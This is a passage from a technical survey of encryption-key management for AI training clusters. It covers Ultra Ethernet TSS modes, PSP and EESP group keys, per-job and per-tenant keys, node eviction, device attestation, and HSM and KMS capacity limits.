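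The security header takes 12 bytes, or 16 with an SSI. With the tag, TSS adds 28 or 32 bytes to each packet, less than 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. The tag must cover every field used in key derivation, including the source address. If an attacker changes that address in transit, B derives the wrong key and drops the packet. The operator can choose how many headers stay readable, and the most secure setting encrypts all the Ultra Ethernet headers after the security header.

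B needed no earlier contact with A, which avoids a handshake but makes replay harder to prevent. TSS does not exchange fresh random numbers as MKA and IKEv2 do, so an attacker could record the packet that opened a connection and send it again. TSS relies on Ultra Ethernet's packet delivery layer to block such replays. That layer rejects repeated sequence numbers on its ordinary reliable connections and controls the starting number so that an old packet cannot open a new connection.

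Two other delivery modes lack this protection. One is for operations that have the same result when repeated, and the other does not guarantee delivery. Applications that use them need their own defence if a replay could cause harm. The SDME can raise the epoch to shorten the time an attacker has to replay a packet, if receivers are set to reject packets from old epochs.

Encrypted and unencrypted services can run on the same NIC. A sending NIC must drop a packet that it cannot encrypt rather than send it in plaintext. A receiving NIC passes on unencrypted packets but marks them as unauthenticated, and a later check confirms that each service receives only packets from its own domain. Operators should test this check, because an attacker can send unencrypted packets without a key.

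### What a per-source key achieves

Cluster mode gives every NIC a different traffic key, so two NICs can use the same counter value without repeating a nonce under the same key. TSS relies entirely on these separate keys when the source is an IPv6 address without an SSI, because the nonce then contains the SDI instead of the source.

Separate keys also limit the damage from a faulty NIC. If A repeats a nonce, an attacker can alter only packets that A sent. In direct mode, all members use the same key, so the repeated nonce would let the attacker alter packets from any member. Each key also encrypts less data. If all 65,536 NICs in the example cluster send at the same rate, a cluster-mode key encrypts 1/65,536 as many packets as a direct-mode key would.

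Someone who steals A's traffic key can read what A sends to any destination until the key changes, but cannot use it to derive the SDK or another NIC's key.

These benefits depend on unique SSIs. If the SDME gives two NICs the same SSI, they derive the same key and produce the same nonce whenever their epochs and counters match. Cluster mode offers no protection against this error, so the SDME should check for duplicates before it issues an SSI.

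A per-source key also does not prove the source to other members. Suppose that B wants to send C a packet that appears to come from A:

1. B already has the SDK, because it belongs to the domain.
2. B knows the label and A's address, and it can choose a counter value and use the current epoch.
3. B computes A's traffic key with the same formula that A uses.
4. B encrypts its packet with that key and puts A's address in the IP header.

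C derives the same key and the tag is correct, so C accepts the packet as A's. B can also decrypt any packet from A to C that it captures. Adding C's address to the derivation would not help, because every member can compute any key derived only from the SDK and visible inputs. The tag therefore proves that some member of the domain created the packet, but not which one.

In this example, B is an attacker who has extracted the SDK from NIC B or taken over the trusted part of its hardware. A user's program on B's host should not be able to carry out this attack, because privileged software assigns the identifiers. If the identifiers are IP addresses, edge switches can also drop packets with a false source address, although TSS does not rely on switches for security. The NICs need pairwise keys to prove a packet's source to other members by encryption alone.

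### Client-server mode

In client-server mode, only the server has the SDK. Each client gets a key derived from the SDK and its own identifier, and uses it as a direct-mode key. Without the SDK, a client cannot derive another client's key, so it cannot read that client's traffic or impersonate it to the server. The server stores one SDK however many clients it has, just as a PSP receiver stores only its device key.

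| Direction | What the client does | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Client A to server | Encrypts with its stored key | Derives the key with label "U1" and A's identifier |
| Server to client A | Decrypts with its stored key | Derives the key with label "U2" and A's identifier |

The consortium suggests this mode for accelerators that run different models for different tenants. It also suits storage servers, whose clients have no reason to read each other's data.

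The specification's example gives client A's key the same name in both directions, but the labels "U1" and "U2" in the formulas produce different keys. A client that follows the formulas exactly needs one key for sending and another for receiving. Operators should therefore test this mode between different vendors' NICs before relying on it.

The server or the SDME has to deliver each client's keys and send new ones whenever the epoch increases, because both formulas include the epoch and a client without the SDK cannot compute its keys for the next one. A training job could avoid trusting all its members by making every NIC the server of its own domain, but each sender would then need a key for every peer, as in PSP.

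### Group keys in PSP and IPsec

In July 2026, Broadcom proposed a cluster mode for PSP in which a group of NICs shares a device key. A sender could then derive a traffic key itself, and NICs would no longer need to exchange keys for each connection. The Linux kernel documentation treats a device key known only to the receiver as fundamental to PSP, so sharing that key changes the protocol's trust model.

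A shared device key would also affect other parts of PSP:

- A group needs a protected way to load the same device key into every member, instead of letting each NIC generate its own.
- Two NICs that used the same SPI would get the same traffic key, so the SPI or another input has to identify the sender.
- Two NICs that fill the IV from a clock could produce the same IV at the same moment, which is dangerous if they also share a traffic key.
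- Members of a group would have to replace their device key together instead of independently.

Operators cannot assume that an existing PSP NIC will support cluster mode.

The IPsec community is considering a similar approach. Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, propose derived keys for EESP, an extended version of IPsec's packet format that an IETF working group is developing. The endpoints receive one or more root keys in advance and combine them into a master secret. Both sender and receiver then compute:

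traffic key = KDF(master secret, profile label, context, output length)

The context must include an identifier for the key's scope (such as a group), an identifier for the device or connection, and an epoch. If both directions use the same root keys, the context must also include the direction. The draft does not yet specify a KDF or the exact packet layout, so two companies could not build compatible NICs from it. It also does not solve replay protection for receivers that store no state.

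Xia and colleagues cover some uses that TSS does not. In a pool of NICs that serve the same virtual machines, any NIC could take over a connection because it can derive the key. But if two NICs send on one connection, they derive the same key, so the draft requires an extra field unique to each sender. Another use joins several trust domains in an AI cluster. A DPU or switch at the boundary decrypts traffic with one domain's key and re-encrypts it with the next domain's. This limits how widely each root key must be distributed, but that device handles plaintext and can derive keys for both domains.

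Neither TSS nor this draft fully specifies how a group key reaches its members. *Group Key Management Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Smyslov and Weis, 2025) defines a protocol for this in IPsec. The document, RFC 9838, replaced RFC 6407 in November 2025. A central key server registers each member and gives authorised members the group's security associations, which let them exchange multicast or other group traffic as IPsec packets. The server later sends them new keys through a separate rekeying procedure.

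| Design | Who holds the group key | What the NICs derive | How the key arrives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSS direct mode | SDME and all members | Nothing | From the SDME, by a method left to implementers | Published industry specification |
| TSS cluster mode | SDME and all members | A key for each source | As in direct mode | Published industry specification |
| TSS client-server mode | Server, and the SDME if it issues the keys | The server derives keys for each client | The server or SDME gives clients their own keys | Published industry specification |
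| Cluster-mode PSP | All NICs in the cluster | Traffic keys, at both ends | Needs a new way to load a shared device key | Company proposal |
| EESP stateless encryption | All endpoints in the same scope | Keys for each device or connection | Installed in advance, by a method left open | Individual IETF draft, expiring 4 January 2027 |
| RFC 9838 | Key server and all members | No per-source keys | Through IKEv2 registration and rekeying | IETF Proposed Standard |

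RFC 9838 could also be a model for the key-delivery protocol that TSS lacks. An SDME could use the same registration and rekeying pattern, although its messages would need to carry TSS's identifiers and epochs as well as keys. Smyslov's draft for PSP already reuses a key-delivery field from RFC 9838, which suggests that this adaptation is practical. Until vendors agree on a delivery protocol, each operator has to secure the path between the SDME and the NICs, and anyone who can read the traffic on that path gets the key for the whole domain.

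If all members of a group belong to one owner, cluster mode is a better choice than direct mode because it adds only a few AES operations per packet and limits the effects of a faulty counter. Direct mode is the fallback for NICs that support nothing else. A dense training job with few peers per NIC can still use pairwise keys with little overhead, and should if one compromised NIC must not be able to read or forge the rest of the job's traffic.

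## Keys for each job and each tenant

The scope of a key is the set of devices that can use it to read packets or create packets that others accept. A group key protects traffic only from devices outside the group, so the operator has to decide which NICs belong in it. In a cluster that serves several customers, or tenants, the usual choices are one group for each job or one for each tenant.

MACsec cannot give each job its own key, because a cable between switches carries packets from many jobs under one SAK. IKEv2 and ordinary PSP keys each cover less than a job, so the key manager only has to decide which NICs may set up keys with each other. An Ultra Ethernet secure domain can match a job exactly, though the Ultra Ethernet Consortium also allows several jobs in one domain if they don't need to be isolated from each other.

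One key per job is the better default. A tenant-wide key needs fewer deliveries and lets jobs exchange data, but it stays in use much longer, and one compromised node endangers all the tenant's jobs.

### Labels that do not encrypt

Networks also separate jobs and tenants with labels, some of which have "key" in their names:

| Label | Size | What it controls | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAN tag | 12 bits | Which ports a switch may forward a frame to | Network administrator |
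| InfiniBand partition key (P_Key) | 16 bits | Which ports may exchange packets | Subnet manager |
| InfiniBand management key (M_Key) | 64 bits | Who may change a port's settings | Subnet manager |
| Ultra Ethernet JobID | 24 bits | Which processes and memory a message may reach | Job launcher or other privileged software |

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand instead of Ethernet. According to NVIDIA, InfiniBand keys are access tokens and are not used in cryptographic operations. A partition key (P_Key) has 15 bits that identify the partition and one bit that marks a full or limited member. The receiving NIC, or the switch next to it, drops any packet whose P_Key does not match. Two limited members cannot communicate with each other. These checks stop a tenant's program from sending packets into another tenant's partition, but anyone who taps a cable can still read the data.

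M_Keys only authorise management messages, but they resemble cryptographic keys more closely because the subnet manager can generate and replace them automatically. NVIDIA's *Security Features* describes a separate M_Key for each port and gives an example configuration that replaces the keys every 24 hours on devices that can store two.

M_Keys also fail open, which would be unacceptable for a traffic key. When a port receives a message with the wrong M_Key, it alerts the subnet manager and waits for a response, by default for 60 seconds. If none comes, it stops enforcing the key so that a replacement manager can take over. That helps a network recover from a crashed manager, but a NIC that loses contact with its key manager should never fall back to plaintext.

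### One job from start to finish

Suppose that a tenant asks for 1,024 accelerators in the example cluster, each with its own NIC:

| Step | Action | Component that authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allocate the nodes | Scheduler, after checking what the tenant may use |
| 2 | Create a secure domain and its key | Key manager, after confirming that the request came from the scheduler |
| 3 | Send the key to the 1,024 NICs | Key manager, after checking each NIC's identity and, ideally, its software |
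| 4 | Install the key | Trusted part of the NIC or DPU, after confirming that the key manager sent it |
| 5 | Let the job's processes use the key | Job launcher, which assigns their JobID and secure domain |
| 6 | Start the ranks | Scheduler, once every NIC is ready |
| 7 | Erase the key | Key manager, once the launcher confirms that the ranks have stopped |

A tenant can request a job but should not be able to choose the members of its domain. Otherwise, it could add its own NIC to another tenant's domain and receive the key.

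Key delivery adds little to the start-up time. At the 10,000 deliveries a second assumed earlier, 1,024 NICs would receive their keys in about 0.1 seconds. Each NIC needs one key per job, so the average load depends on how long jobs last, not on how many NICs each job uses. If every job lasted 10 minutes, the whole cluster would need about 109 deliveries a second.

Identifiers could run out before capacity does. If all those jobs used eight NICs each, the cluster would start about 14 jobs a second and use up the 16.8 million possible secure domain identifiers (SDIs) in two weeks. JobIDs are the same size and would run out just as fast, so the key manager has to recycle both. Recycling a JobID before the launcher has removed its old assignments could give a leftover process access to the next job's memory. Recycling an SDI too early is less dangerous, because a NIC with the old key would fail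 to decrypt the new job's packets.

The key manager should generate each job's key at random. If it derived the key from a root key instead, someone who later stole the root key could recompute the job's key. When the job ends, the key manager must erase its copy of the key, and the scheduler should not give a node to another tenant until the node's NIC confirms that it has erased its copy.

The consortium notes that an administrator can keep a domain's settings between runs to start the next job faster. For this job, that would save about a tenth of a second, too little to justify using one key for several jobs.

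### How Ultra Ethernet ties applications to keys

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2* (2026) requires a privileged component, such as the job launcher, to assign each JobID. The launcher sends the NIC's kernel driver a request that maps the JobID to a process and, optionally, to a service within that process. The request can also include security bindings, which connect the process to a secure domain. A program may pass its JobID to the network library, but the hardware must check it.

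The NICs then check the labels at both ends. The sender's NIC must be able to restrict each SDI to the JobIDs that may use it. The receiver's NIC checks that the packet's SDI may reach the addressed process, and otherwise drops the message without a reply. Where the JobID is not part of the address, as in most client-server traffic, the receiver's NIC must also check that the JobID may access the particular buffer, not just that it is valid somewhere on that NIC.

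Two settings could weaken this separation. The first is a fallback that gives every program without an assigned JobID the same one, 16,777,215, so a cluster with several tenants should turn it off. The second is the default for registered memory, which a program makes available for remote access. The NIC accepts any JobID unless the program limits the memory to one JobID, so a server for several tenants should always set this limit.

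The Ultra Ethernet Consortium left JobID assignment unchanged in version 1.0.3.

This design depends on tenants not controlling the privileged component. If tenants rent virtual machines, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can protect JobIDs and source addresses. A tenant who rents a whole machine usually controls its kernel, including the NIC's driver. The consortium's proposed Linux interface has a field for the key, so a tenant who controls the kernel could copy the key as it passed through. On machines rented whole, the key manager should therefore deliver keys to a DPU or directly to the NIC's trusted hardware, which should also enforce the JobIDs.

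### A proposal for Linux

Linux programs use RDMA through a kernel subsystem that already has protection domains. A protection domain groups a process's network endpoints with the memory they may access, but it does not represent a job that runs on many machines. Hefty (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 00/13] Ultra Ethernet driver introduction*, proposed three new objects in an April 2025 discussion among Linux developers:

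| Object | Where it belongs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Security key | The NIC, where several processes can share it | Encryption settings |
| Job | The NIC, where several processes can share it | The transport protocol and, optionally, an address, a JobID and a security key |
| Job key | One protection domain | A reference to one job |

A job key gives a process permission to use a job, but does not encrypt anything. When a packet arrives, the NIC looks up the endpoint, the JobID and the requested memory. It allows access only if all three lead to the same protection domain. If the memory is limited to one job, they must also lead to the same job key.

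Processes in a job could therefore share a JobID and an encryption key while keeping their memory separate. Separating the security key from the job also helps if a job needs different JobIDs on different networks, because all those JobIDs can refer to one key.

Hefty would let an endpoint receive messages either from any job or only from jobs in its own protection domain. A cluster with several tenants should use the stricter option.

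### Keys that the ranks exchange themselves

Many scientific and some AI programs communicate through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard for libraries that pass messages between ranks. An MPI library can encrypt messages in software without help from the NIC. To distribute a key, each rank can create a temporary key pair at start-up and send its public key to rank 0. Rank 0 then generates a random job key and sends each rank a copy encrypted using that rank's public key.

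The operator's key manager never sees this key, which is an advantage for a tenant that does not trust it. But someone has to authenticate the public keys, because an attacker who controls a switch could replace them with its own and receive the job key. The launcher could authenticate them by giving each rank a signed credential. The job key is also stored in ordinary memory, where a compromised program or kernel can copy it. Software encryption would have trouble keeping up with an 800 Gb/s NIC, and data that moves directly between accelerators and the NIC would first have to pass through the encryption code. Encryption in the NIC is more practical for large training jobs.

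### When nodes join or leave

The keys that must change depend on whether a new node may read traffic sent before it joined, and whether a node that has left could still read traffic sent afterwards.

In an Ultra Ethernet secure domain, a new member receives the current secure domain key (SDK). It can then decrypt any recorded packet sent under that SDK, including packets from before it joined. A former member that kept the SDK can also decrypt packets sent under it after leaving. Fixing either problem requires a new SDK. Raising the epoch is not enough, because anyone with the SDK can derive the keys for every epoch.

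| Change | Group key | Pairwise keys |
|---|---|---|
| A failed node is replaced | Replace it, unless the failed NIC confirms that it erased the key | Delete the failed node's keys and create keys for its replacement |
| A job gains nodes | Keep it if the new nodes may read earlier traffic, otherwise replace it first | Create keys for the new nodes |
| A job releases nodes | Replace it, unless all released NICs confirm that they erased the key | Delete the released nodes' keys |
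| A suspect node is evicted | Replace it immediately | Delete the node's keys and withdraw its permission to create more |

#### A failed node is replaced

The new node works for the same tenant and usually loads a saved copy of the model, so it can be allowed to read the earlier traffic. The failed node is the problem because it may be unable to confirm that it erased the SDK, and a technician may later return it to service for another tenant. The key manager should replace the SDK whenever a node disappears without confirming the erasure. This takes 1,024 deliveries and, again, about 0.1 seconds.

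If the failed node comes back to the same domain without its packet counter, it needs a fresh epoch or a new SDK.

With pairwise keys, if one node fails, the others can keep the keys they share with each other. A node with 31 peers has keys for only those 31 pairs, so its failure affects no other traffic.

#### An elastic job grows

An elastic job can gain or lose nodes while it runs. Suppose the job grows from 1,024 to 1,536 nodes. If the new nodes are allowed to read everything the job has already sent, the key manager can give the current SDK to the 512 new NICs without changing the keys on the others.

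New nodes must not receive the job's existing SDK if, for example, the first part of the job used confidential data that they must not see. The key manager then has to move the 1,024 existing nodes to a new SDK before it admits the others. Because the new nodes cannot read packets sent under the old SDK, they should start only when every existing member is sending under the new one.

Admitting the new nodes together saves work, as it does in MKA groups. Changing the SDK once takes 1,536 deliveries, compared with 655,616 if it changed for each arrival.

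#### A suspect node is evicted

If an attacker may control a node, the key manager cannot rely on that node's confirmation that it erased a key, so it must send a new SDK to the other 1,023 NICs, encrypted under each NIC's own wrapping key. Sending every member the same message, encrypted under the old SDK, would be faster, but the evicted node could decrypt it too.

For very large groups, the key manager can arrange wrapping keys in a binary tree. Each NIC holds the keys on the path from its position to the top. When a NIC leaves, the key manager replaces only the keys on that NIC's path. With 65,536 members, this takes 31 encrypted keys instead of 65,535, and all 31 can travel in one message to everyone. The tree requires each NIC to store more keys, and a job of 1,024 NICs hardly needs it.

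The Ultra Ethernet Consortium gives two ways to remove a NIC. The key manager can replace the SDK within the domain, or it can create a new domain and move the remaining NICs to it. Replacing the SDK is simpler because the SDI stays the same and the launcher doesn't have to reconnect processes to a new domain. But receivers accept both the old and the new key during the change, so the evicted node can still forge packets. After an eviction, the key manager should keep this overlap short, even if the job has to resend some packets.

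With IKEv2, the evicted node's peers must receive a policy that rejects it before its keys are deleted, because its certificate would otherwise let it set up new ones. With PSP, the peers' software must reject the node's SPIs, because their NICs will accept its keys until they discard the device keys used to derive them. According to the Linux kernel documentation, disabling PSP on a device stops it from receiving PSP packets but may not stop it from sending them.

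None of these measures protects packets that the attacker recorded under a key it had already copied.

### Several tenants on one NIC

A physical NIC can appear to the host as several separate NICs, called virtual functions. The host can assign one to each tenant's virtual machine.

In Ultra Ethernet, only one operating system can use a given endpoint. Two virtual machines on one NIC therefore have separate endpoints and addresses, and can join different secure domains. However, if two tenants' domains share connection state in the NIC and one has the wrong key, the failed connection may also disrupt the other.

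PSP is harder to divide because all of a NIC's receive keys come from its device key. A manufacturer can give each virtual function its own device key, or the virtual functions can share one device key and each receive its own range of SPIs. The table compares these designs for a NIC with 256 virtual functions. It assumes that the NIC keeps two device keys at a time and never issues the same SPI twice under one device key.

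| | Separate device keys | Shared device key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for device keys | 16 kB | 64 bytes |
| SPIs for each function | 2.1 billion | 8.4 million |
| Time to use them up at 100,000 new connections a second | 6 hours | 84 seconds |
| What a stolen device key exposes | One tenant's incoming traffic | All tenants' incoming traffic |
| Effect of discarding device keys | Ends one tenant's connections | Ends every tenant's connections |
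| What the NIC must know to derive a key | The SPI and the virtual function | The SPI |

Google designed PSP for a peak of 100,000 connections a second, and few tenants will come near that rate. A training job with 31 peers per NIC would use a tiny part of either range. The limit matters for tenants that run busy servers, because one of them could force the NIC to replace the device key for everyone.

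A change of tenant is a more common problem. The previous tenant may have kept traffic keys for its SPIs. If each function has its own device keys, the host can discard both keys for that tenant's function without affecting other tenants. If the device keys are shared, the host must either interrupt every tenant or leave the old SPI range unused until the NIC has replaced both keys, which could take two days with daily replacement.

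The shared design also depends on the NIC rejecting requests for SPIs outside a tenant's range. If this check fails, a tenant can request another tenant's traffic keys and decrypt its packets. Separate device keys avoid this risk, but the NIC must identify the virtual function a packet is for before decrypting it. This is easy if each function has its own outer IP address. If the functions share an outer address and the tenant's address is encrypted, the NIC needs another unencrypted field to choose the device key.

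Separate device keys are worth the extra 16 kilobytes on a NIC whose tenants change often or do not trust each other. A shared device key is reasonable if the host runs PSP on behalf of its tenants. NVIDIA describes an application that works this way, with PSP transparent to the virtual machines and containers. Tenants then hold no traffic keys, but they have to trust the host.

Linux supports PSP in containers in a similar way. The kernel documentation describes a flag that shows the container that the PSP device belongs to a different network namespace (an isolated set of network interfaces and settings).

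### Storage shared by several jobs

A storage server has to communicate with many jobs that must not read each other's data. It does not fit neatly into any one job's domain:

| Arrangement | Keys the server holds | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| One group key for the server and all its clients | 1 | Any client can decrypt other clients' storage traffic |
| The server joins each job's domain | 1 per job | A compromised server also exposes traffic between accelerators |
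| Each job has a second domain for storage | 1 per job | The server needs a new key whenever a job starts |
| Client-server mode | 1 | Each client needs its own key |

The second arrangement reuses the job's existing key, which is convenient but would let the server, and anyone who took it over, decrypt gradients that the server never needs to handle. A separate storage domain avoids this, and the consortium allows a JobID to use more than one SDI. With 8,192 jobs running, the server's NIC would need 524 kilobytes for SDKs, counting an old and a new one for each job, which may be more than its table can hold.

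Client-server mode is usually the better choice, because the server needs only one SDK and clients still cannot read each other's traffic.

Each client's keys belong to a NIC, not to a job. If a node passes from tenant A to tenant B and keeps the same identifier, it gets the same keys as before, and tenant A could use a copy of them to decrypt tenant B's storage traffic. For each job, the key manager should either give the NIC a new identifier or raise its epoch. Raising the epoch works because the client cannot derive the next epoch's keys without the SDK, and the consortium allows separate epochs for individual sources. The server must also reject the old identifier or epoch, or tenant A could still send requests with its old keys.

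Encryption alone does not control which files a client may open. The consortium expects servers to identify clients by JobID, but a valid tag proves only that the sender had that client NIC's key. An attacker who controls the software that assigns JobIDs on that node could put another job's JobID in the packet. The server should therefore keep its own list of which client identifier belongs to which job. With a 4-byte identifier and a 3-byte JobID per client, a list of 65,536 clients takes about 459 kilobytes, which fits easily in the server's main memory.

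The server can still read the data after decryption. A tenant that does not trust the server has to encrypt files before sending them, using a key separate from the job's traffic keys. Saved models often outlast the job that created them, and the tenant could not read them if their only key disappeared when the job ended.

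## Where the root keys are kept: device identity, key-management services and HSMs

Every method of distributing keys relies on a secret that the device already has. A NIC needs a private key to authenticate under 802.1X or IKEv2. To receive a group key, it needs a wrapping key that no other NIC shares. All 70,656 devices in the example cluster (65,536 NICs and 5,120 switches) therefore need an initial secret. The key manager also has root keys, which operators usually keep in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

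### How a new device proves what it is

The IEEE 802.1AR standard defines a device identity that the manufacturer installs, consisting of a private key in protected storage and a certificate that links the matching public key to the device's serial number. The device signs a fresh random number to prove that it is the one named in the certificate. The signature does not show what firmware the device is running, and an attacker who has replaced the firmware may still be able to use the key.

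The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the Trusted Computing Group, ties the identity to the firmware. The chip contains a unique device secret (UDS), which only its fixed start-up code can read. That code hashes the first layer of firmware and computes a new secret, called a compound device identifier (CDI), before it locks the UDS until the next restart. Each layer does the same for the next:

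CDI₁ = KDF(UDS, hash of layer 1)

CDI₂ = KDF(CDI₁, hash of layer 2)

In a common arrangement, layer 1 is small and rarely changes. It derives a long-term key pair from CDI₁, and the manufacturer certifies the public key. Layer 1 then derives another key pair for layer 2 from CDI₂ and signs a certificate that includes layer 2's hash. Any change to layer 2, whether from tampering or an ordinary firmware update, gives it a different key and a certificate with a different hash. The manufacturer has to certify the device again only if layer 1 changes.

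The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, gives other machines a standard way to check all this:

1. The verifier and the device agree on a protocol version and algorithms.
2. The verifier reads the device's certificates and checks them against the manufacturer's root certificate.
3. The verifier sends a random number and asks for measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and its settings.
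4. The device signs the measurements together with the random number, so nobody can replay an old answer.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. The two sides can then run a Diffie-Hellman exchange and use the resulting encrypted session to deliver keys.

A NIC's host or a management controller usually relays SPDM messages to it. A compromised host cannot forge the NIC's signature, but it can forward the verifier's requests to a genuine NIC elsewhere and return that NIC's responses. The verifier should therefore deliver keys only inside the SPDM session, where the host cannot read them, and check that the NIC's serial number belongs in that server.

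*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research NIC that follows the same pattern on a programmable chip. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. When the NIC starts, its firmware loads a small controller program, generates a key pair for it, and uses the burned-in key to sign the program's hash and public key. A remote verifier sends a random number, checks the signed reply, and opens a TLS connection to the controller. The verifier sends the NIC's shared keys and the rest of its hardware configuration only after these steps. An automated prover confirmed that an attacker cannot make the verifier finish with a device in the wrong state. The proof assumes an honest manufacturer and supply chain, as must every operator who relies on manufacturers' certificates.

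### Enrolment and the operator's own certificate

A manufacturer's certificate is a poor credential for daily use. Every customer's NICs have one from the same issuer, it normally lasts as long as the device, and it does not show which cluster a NIC belongs to. The operator therefore uses it once, to issue a certificate of its own:

1. The operator records the serial numbers it has bought and the server or rack position planned for each.
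2. The new device connects to a restricted network, from which it can reach only the enrolment service.
3. The enrolment service checks the device's certificate, measurements and serial number.
4. The device generates a new key pair and requests a certificate for the public key, using its manufacturer's key to sign the request.
5. The operator's certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate that names the device and its role.
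6. The device uses the new certificate to open a protected session with the key manager, and the two agree on a wrapping key.

When the operator sells or scraps the NIC, it revokes its own certificate and the manufacturer's certificate remains valid for the next owner.

The CA's private key belongs in an HSM, because anyone who has it can create any number of devices that the cluster will trust. HSMs can sign certificates fast enough for the example cluster. AWS reports that CloudHSM, its rented HSM clusters, can make about 3,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second with two of its newer HSMs and about 7,000 with six. Two would sign certificates for the whole example cluster in about 24 seconds. Even if the certificates lasted only one day, the average load would be less than one signature a second.

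Short-lived certificates need automatic renewal. Google automates this in Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), which its machines and services use to authenticate each other. According to Google Cloud's *Application Layer Transport Security*, each workload receives its credentials when it starts, and ALTS rotates and revokes certificates without any work by application developers.

### From the HSM to the NIC

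Software usually reaches an HSM through a key-management service (KMS), which checks who is asking, passes permitted requests to the HSM and logs them. Suppose that the key manager stores every NIC's wrapping key in a database, encrypted under a single database key. To send a group key to a job's NICs:

1. The key manager sends the encrypted database key to the KMS.
2. The HSM decrypts it with the root key, and the KMS returns it over TLS.
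3. The key manager decrypts the wrapping keys for the job's NICs, generates a group key, and encrypts a copy for each NIC.
4. On each server, a program called a node agent receives that NIC's copy and gives it to the driver.
5. The driver passes the encrypted copy to the NIC, which decrypts it and writes the group key into a register or key table.

| Place | Keys there | Form | Software that could read them |
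|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Root key | In clear, inside the device | HSM firmware |
| KMS | Database key | In clear while the KMS returns it | The KMS process that handles the TLS connection |
| Key manager | Database key, wrapping keys, group key | In clear in memory | The key manager and its operating system |
| Node agent | Group key | Wrapped | None |
| Driver | Group key | Wrapped | None |
| NIC register | Group key | In clear | NIC firmware, unless the hardware makes the register write-only |

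This requires a NIC that can unwrap keys. Many drivers need the key unencrypted, so the key manager sends it to the node agent over TLS, and anyone with full control of the server can copy it from the agent or the kernel. PSP on Linux has the same weakness, because the traffic keys pass through the memory of both hosts even though the device key stays in the hardware. Running the node agent and driver on a DPU keeps the keys away from a tenant who controls the server.

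The KMS itself may hold keys unencrypted, depending on the type of key. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* (April 2026) explains that the service's processes never handle HSM-protected keys in decrypted form. For software-protected keys, each KMS server has a copy of the master key that encrypts them. An operator should use the HSM option for the root key, which is used so rarely that the slower hardware makes no difference.

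### Why an HSM cannot supply every traffic key

Having an HSM create or wrap every traffic key would seem safer, because the key manager would never hold a root key or database key. The table gives the time this would take at published limits, assuming one HSM or KMS call per wrapped group key or per traffic key, with two traffic keys for each pair of NICs.

| Service | Calls per second | Group key for 65,536 NICs | Sparse job with 31 peers per NIC | Full mesh |
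|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, three largest regions by quota | 100,000 | 0.7 s | 20 s | 12 hours |
| AWS KMS, usual default | 10,000 | 6.6 s | 3.4 min | 5 days |
| Azure Managed HSM, one partition | 2,100 | 31 s | 16 min | 24 days |
| AWS KMS with a CloudHSM key store | 1,800 | 36 s | 19 min | 28 days |
| Google Cloud HSM, default | 500 | 2.2 min | 68 min | 99 days |

The AWS limits come from *Request quotas*, and customers can ask AWS to raise all of them except the 1,800. Microsoft's *Scaling guidance* gives the Azure figure as a measured maximum for wrapping 256-bit AES keys, and throughput can be up to three times higher when all three partitions of an instance are working. Google now counts tokens instead of calls. Google Cloud's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 3,000,000 HSM tokens a minute, and each symmetric operation uses 100, so the limit is 500 operations a second. Google lets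 customers exceed this default when it has spare capacity, but an operator cannot rely on that when planning a restart.

The average load is lighter than these bursts. With ten-minute jobs, the cluster needs 109 group keys wrapped a second, which every service in the table could handle. Pairwise keys for 31 peers would require about 3,400 calls a second, which exceeds three of the five limits. PSP with a key per connection would require even more. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh reported a peak of 100,000 new connections a second, which would need 200,000 calls a second with one key for each direction, twice AWS's largest default quota.

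HSMs also have little room for keys. Microsoft's *Service limits* for Azure Cloud HSM allow at most 3,200 AES keys. Its *Service limits* for Managed HSM allow 5,000 keys per instance and five instances per subscription in each region, or 25,000 keys. Even one wrapping key per NIC, 65,536 in total, would exceed these limits. Managed HSM can also create only one key a second, so creating that many would take 18 hours. The key manager therefore keeps the wrapping keys in an encrypted database outside the HSM.

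#### Deriving keys

The key manager can ask the KMS for one random root key per job and compute the job's traffic keys itself:

traffic key from NIC i to NIC j = KDF(job root key, i ‖ j)

The KMS then handles one call per job, no matter how many pairs the job uses. So a cluster full of ten-minute, eight-NIC jobs would need only 14 calls a second. An ordinary processor can compute the two million traffic keys for the large sparse job in seconds, but the key manager still has to deliver them.

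AWS KMS can generate a job root key with GenerateDataKey, which returns the key both in plaintext and encrypted under a KMS root key. The encrypted copy is useful for decrypting stored files later, but keeping it is a risk for a job's traffic. A thief who obtained that copy and later gained access to the KMS root key could recompute all the job's traffic keys. The key manager should discard the encrypted copy immediately, and erase the job root key when the job ends.

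#### Caching keys

Caching reduces the calls further. According to Microsoft, Azure services that encrypt stored data with customers' keys cache the results of their HSM calls and make only a few an hour. Google's KMS servers fetch their master key when they start and get a new copy every day.

AWS also recommends that customers who exceed their quota cache data keys and reuse them. That does not suit link encryption, because two NICs given the same cached traffic key could repeat each other's nonces. The key manager should cache the database key instead. Ten key-manager servers that each renewed their copy once an hour would make 240 KMS calls a day.

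A server with a cached key can keep using it after the operator withdraws its access, until the cache time limit expires. A shorter limit reduces this exposure, but no new job can start if the KMS is unavailable for longer than the limit. An hour is a reasonable starting limit for the database key if the KMS has servers in several buildings. An operator with only one KMS site may need a longer limit.

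### Starting again after a full outage

After a power failure, a KMS can cause the same circular dependency as an 802.1X authentication server if the path to it runs over links that are waiting for keys. The KMS may also depend on another service. Google's KMS servers, for example, cannot start until they have fetched their master key.

Google Cloud's *Default encryption* (2024) describes how Google encrypts stored data. Each piece of data has its own key, and a service called Keystore holds the keys that wrap those keys. Keystore runs as thousands of copies on ordinary production machines, which keeps each operation fast. A much smaller service, Root Keystore, protects Keystore's master key and runs only on dedicated machines.

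Apart from a backup, the key at the top exists only in the memory of those dedicated machines. A machine that restarts gets the key from others that are still running, so the machines don't depend on a central server. If every machine in a region restarted at once, staff would have to fetch the backup from secure hardware in a physical safe that only a few employees can open.

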